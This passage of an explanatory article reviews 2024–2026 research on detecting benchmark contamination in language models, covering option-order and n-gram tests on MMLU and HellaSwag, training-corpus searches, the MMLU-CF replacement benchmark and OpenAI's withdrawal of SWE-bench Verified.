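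The team then checked what remained with the same 13-gram rule that the GPT-3 team used. This strict rule flagged 11.2% of MMLU as contaminated. Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 82.3% on the full benchmark and 83.2% without the contaminated questions. Qwen2-7B-Instruct also scored slightly higher without them, at 71.3% instead of 70.5%. The team concluded that contamination did not significantly affect its models' performance. It also considered most of the matches across its test sets false positives, mainly because common code snippets and equations appear in many unrelated texts.

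The MMLU figures imply that Qwen2-72B-Instruct answered only about 75% of the questions with overlaps correctly, compared with an average of 82.3% on the whole benchmark. This is some evidence against a large benefit from contamination. But the questions with overlaps may also be harder than the rest, and longer questions are more likely to share 13 tokens with another text. The comparison can't show how the model would have scored on the same questions if it hadn't seen them.

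The analysis is a partial defence of Qwen's MMLU score. Its nine test sets don't include C-Eval, CMMLU or CMB, so it doesn't cover the benchmark on which the shuffling test found the strongest evidence of exposure.

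## 2025 and 2026: retests, rival methods and the effect on scores

For each benchmark, Ni and colleagues had deliberately trained only one model on the questions. In May 2025, Hidayat and colleagues repeated the experiment with four newer models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in two sizes (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Google's Gemma-7B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. They used MMLU and the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag, and compared the original-order test with several alternatives.

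### The retest

For each model and benchmark, Hidayat and colleagues picked 600 questions that the model answered wrongly and whose text had above-average perplexity, so the model was less likely to have seen them before. They trained the model on 300 of these for ten passes and then ran every test on all 600.

The original-order test had F1 scores of 79% to 85% on MMLU and 78% to 96% on HellaSwag. Flagging every question would have given 67%. An n-gram test scored 82% to 88% on MMLU and 96% to 100% on HellaSwag, and did best in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. The n-gram test gives the model the question and any earlier options, has it write the next option, and compares the result with the published text. It flags the question if at least one of the four options is a close match. Because this test needs only generated text, it also works on models whose developers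 don't release token probabilities.

Hidayat and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of scorings. Their two-option variant writes out the question with only two of its options, in every possible ordered pair. It flags the question if the first two published options, in their published order, have the highest log probability. A question with n options has n(n − 1) such pairs, so four options need 12 scorings instead of 24, and ten need 90 instead of 3,628,800. The drawback is that different pairs contain different words, and two short options usually have a higher log probability than two long ones, whether or not the model has seen the question.

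The table shows how often three of the tests flagged planted and unplanted questions. The unplanted figures follow from the published precision and recall.

| Benchmark and model | Original-order: planted | Original-order: unplanted | Two-option: planted | Two-option: unplanted | N-gram: planted | N-gram: unplanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 87.3% | 23.7% | 99.3% | 30.0% | 98.7% | 25.0% |
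| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 88.3% | 36.3% | 98.7% | 40.0% | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| MMLU, Gemma-7B | 99.0% | 33.7% | 100.0% | 39.7% | 100.0% | 41.3% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 97.7% | 36.0% | 100.0% | 37.3% | 99.7% | 37.3% |
| HellaSwag, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.7% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 7.3% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| HellaSwag, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 5.0% | 85.0% | 8.3% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| HellaSwag, Gemma-7B | 97.0% | 4.7% | 99.0% | 12.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
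| HellaSwag, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 78.0% | 4.7% | 100.0% | 6.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

On HellaSwag, the original-order test flagged unplanted questions at close to the chance rate of 4.2%. The two-option variant has a chance rate of 1 in 12, or 8.3%, and its four rates average 8.7%. Another variant keeps all four options but drops 12 of the 24 orders because their log probabilities were almost the same as those of other orders. Hidayat and colleagues found that this barely changed the F1 score but raised the false-flag rate on HellaSwag from about 5% to about 8%, as expected when the published order is compared with 11 other orders instead of 23.

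On MMLU, all three tests flagged between 24% and 41% of unplanted questions. The original-order test's rates were higher than the 15% to 20% in the 2024 trial, even though the researchers had chosen unfamiliar questions this time. Earlier exposure is therefore a less convincing explanation than it was for LLaMA2-7B, and the natural-order explanation looks stronger.

Hidayat and colleagues identified a related cause in MMLU, where some questions share the same set of options. Every question in the Moral Scenarios subject uses combinations of "Wrong" and "Not wrong", and other questions use "True" and "False" or "First, Second, Third, Fourth". A model trained on some of these questions can learn the usual order and prefer it in questions it has never seen. It can also write the next option correctly, so the n-gram test has the same weakness. HellaSwag's options are longer and more varied, which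 makes them much harder to guess word for word.

Ten passes also make planted questions easier to detect. In the 2024 trial, the original-order test missed far more of them after one pass than after ten. Hidayat and colleagues don't report results for fewer passes, although they did mix the planted questions with unrelated text and saw no significant drop in performance. Even after ten passes, the original-order test missed 22% to 33% of the planted HellaSwag questions in three of the four models.

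They then ran the n-gram test on the full benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-7B had the most flags on both. This agrees with the 2024 finding about Qwen, but the two results aren't fully independent, because a model that is good at guessing conventional options would get more flags from either test. DeepSeek-7B had flags on 35% of MMLU, no higher than the rate for unplanted questions in three of the four trial models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had very few flags, perhaps because it had seen less of the benchmark, or because a chat model doesn't always continue a text when asked to.

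### Other detectors

Three studies from 2026 raise wider doubts about contamination tests. None tested option shuffling, but some of the problems they found apply to it too.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran three other detectors on 25 models and found that they were correct in 201 of 335 cases (60%). One of them, LLM Dataset Inference, compares a model's scores on a suspect dataset with its scores on similar unseen text. It wrongly flagged MMLU's training split for all three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model with a documented training history. The unseen text came from MMLU's test split, and Zarzecki and colleagues suspected that the two splits differed in difficulty or style. Option shuffling avoids this problem because it compares a question with reordered versions of itself, although natural option orders can cause similar errors.

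The second detector uses a language model to create unseen text. When that model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, its text was easy to tell from the original, and this difference hid any sign that the tested model had memorized the original. The third, CoDeC, checks whether other examples from the same dataset help a model predict the text, since they should help less if the model was trained on it. In one experiment it flagged every dataset, including those the models hadn't trained on, so it was right exactly half the time.

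A negative result can be just as misleading. If a test finds no evidence of contamination, the benchmark may be clean or the test may be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, measure a test's strength by its efficacy e, which is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. If a model has seen a share α of the benchmark, an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs roughly

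m = (2.486 / (α × e))²

questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

For the original-order test, each question scores 1 if flagged and 0 if not, so

e = (r − f) / √(f(1 − f)),

where r is the recall and f the false-flag rate. The one-pass results on MMLU (r = 0.62, f = 0.20) give an efficacy of 1.05. Detecting that a model has seen 5% of the benchmark would then take about 2,240 questions. With only 100 questions, the chance of detecting it is about 13%.

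The formula can overstate the chance of detection for small samples. In all nine settings where Shihab and colleagues could check it properly, the real chance at the recommended sample size was between 1% and 74%, instead of 80%. MMLU is large enough to avoid this problem, but the auditor also has to know the false-flag rate. In the example above, exposure to 5% of the questions raises the share of flags only from 20% to 22.1%. An error of two percentage points in the assumed false-flag rate could hide that difference or make one appear without any exposure, however many questions the auditor uses.

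Shihab and colleagues also trained a small model on planted reading-comprehension questions, with four copies of each. Exact copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then text with its words shuffled. Training on the answers alone left no trace that they could distinguish from ordinary training, even though the answer is the part most likely to raise a score.

The shuffling test can't be used on models that don't reveal token probabilities, including many of the leading commercial ones. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that needs only the model's output. The model predicts selected tokens of a text, with and without related texts from the same dataset placed in front. The added texts tend to help prediction if the dataset is unseen and interfere with it if the dataset is memorized. Across 11 open models with known training data,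 the test ranked a seen dataset above an unseen one about 95% of the time.

The audit worked much less well on five commercial-scale models from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, though Lau and colleagues call these results exploratory. MMLU scored no higher than text from 2026 on any of the five. Lau and colleagues explain that a very capable model already predicts most of MMLU correctly, so the added texts can't change its predictions much. The two Claude models usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made their results unreliable. A low score in this audit is therefore not evidence that a model hasn't seen MMLU.

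### Flagged questions and accuracy

If contamination raised scores substantially, models should do well on questions they have seen. Hidayat and colleagues measured how often five models correctly answered the MMLU questions that the n-gram test had flagged as contaminated for each model.

| Model | Accuracy on its flagged MMLU questions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 39.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 51.2% |
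| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.7% |

DeepSeek-7B answered most of the flagged questions wrongly, though random guessing would get only 25% right. Some of these flags are probably false, and a model can also remember a question's options without knowing the answer. In the planting experiment, too, models often gave wrong answers to questions they had just trained on.

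To see how contamination affected scores, Hidayat and colleagues removed every question that was flagged for at least one model that also answered it correctly. These made up 6,547 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions, or 46.6%. All the models scored lower on the remaining questions, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The models differed widely in size and ability, so their ranking was unlikely to change much.

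The cleaning itself lowers scores, so the lower scores are not good evidence of contamination. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a faulty test flags 40 of the 100 at random. The model will have answered about 28 of the flagged questions correctly. Removing those 28 leaves 72 questions, of which the model answered 42 correctly, so its score falls from 70% to 58%. Removing all 40 flagged questions would leave the score at about 70%.

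The effect is larger for a model with more flags because it loses more of its correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B had the most flags and some of the largest drops, including 35.4% in anatomy. The cleaning may have caused as much of that drop as memorization did.

When Hidayat and colleagues instead removed all flagged questions, regardless of the answers, scores rose, so the models must have done worse on the flagged questions than on the others. As with the Qwen team's overlap analysis, the flagged questions may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that exposure was useless.

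### Direct counts in training data

Searching a training corpus avoids the need to infer exposure from a model's behaviour. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index for 46 terabytes of text. They split each benchmark question into overlapping 50-character strings and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of them appeared somewhere in the corpus. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they searched for the question but not its options.

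Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* finds 13.2% of MMLU's entries in the Pile, an open training corpus from 2020, and 28.4% in DCLM, a much larger corpus drawn from Common Crawl. The DCLM figure is close to the 29.1% that Li and colleagues found with a search engine in 2023. Six Common Crawl snapshots from 2025 each contain between 9.0% and 13.5% of MMLU's entries. HellaSwag is almost absent from all these collections, which is consistent with its very low rate of n-gram flags.

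Like OpenAI's string search for GPT-4, this method can miss reworded questions and produce false matches. Xu, Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort the matches from all their benchmarks. In DCLM, 82.6% of the matches appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. One matching web page had an MMLU finance question with all four options in the published order, the kind of exposure that the original-order test can detect.

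These counts don't show what any particular commercial model trained on, but they could help check the shuffling test. Pythia, a family of open models, trained on the Pile, so an auditor could compare the questions the test flags with the 13.2% of MMLU questions known to be in it. This would be a more realistic check than training a model for ten passes on a small set of planted questions.

Contamination also changes over time. The share of GSM8K's mathematics problems found in Common Crawl was 0.7% in one 2025 snapshot, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. How much of a benchmark enters a model's training data can therefore depend on which snapshots the developer used.

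### Replacing the questions

Another remedy is to build a new benchmark. For *MMLU-CF*, a team at Microsoft Research extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from the web and narrowed them to 20,000. The team reworded each question and shuffled its options, keeping "All of the above" and "None of the above" last. In about half of the questions, it also replaced one option with "None of the other choices". It published 10,000 questions and kept the rest private. Models initially scored about the same on both halves, so a growing advantage on the public half would suggest leakage.

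GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on *MMLU-CF*, but most of this gap has causes other than memorization. The team deliberately chose harder questions, and GPT-4o scored 79.8% on them before any changes. Rewording lowered its score by 1.2 points, shuffling by another 0.7, and the replacement option by 4.5. The replacement option makes a question harder even for a model that was not trained on it, because the model has to rule out every other option. Shuffling lowered the other two models' scores by 0.3 and 0.5 points. Memory of the option order therefore seems to have contributed little to the models' accuracy, although a model that has memorized the text of the right answer could still pick it after a shuffle.

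The published version of *MMLU-CF* reports that model rankings changed considerably. If the flags in the 2024 survey reflected inflated MMLU scores, the scores of the models with the most flags should have fallen the most on the new benchmark. The results for the chat versions of some of those models, with Llama-3-70B for comparison, don't show a clear pattern.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop in points |
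|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | 18.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 72.4% | 57.8% | 14.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5% | 58.1% | 12.4 |

Qwen2-72B, which had the most MMLU flags under the outlier test, lost 5.5 points more than Llama-3-70B, which is consistent with contamination. But GLM-4-9B, which had some of the fewest flags, lost more than Qwen2-7B. Differences in subject mix and difficulty also affect these drops, so they don't establish how much either Qwen model gained from exposure.

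### Trust in benchmarks in late 2026

There are similar doubts about benchmarks that don't use multiple-choice questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, a model has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a more carefully checked version of an earlier benchmark, and developers widely used it to compare coding models.

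OpenAI withdrew that support in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had used GPT-5 to question three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description word for word for at least some problems. Such reproduction is more direct evidence of exposure than a high probability for one option order.

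OpenAI also found signs that exposure had raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter missing from the description, but the model's written reasoning included information about it from a later version of the software. Memory can matter more on these problems than on MMLU because it supplies information that a model can't work out from the task.

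Besides contamination, *SWE-bench Verified* has faulty problems. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, though the unreviewed problems may have flaws too. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page about it.

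OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its models showed fewer and milder signs of contamination there. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken, so its scores were unreliable despite the lower contamination.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail with leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. The second score is informative only if the people who choose the subset ignore the models' answers. Otherwise, they will repeat the selection effect in the cleaned MMLU.
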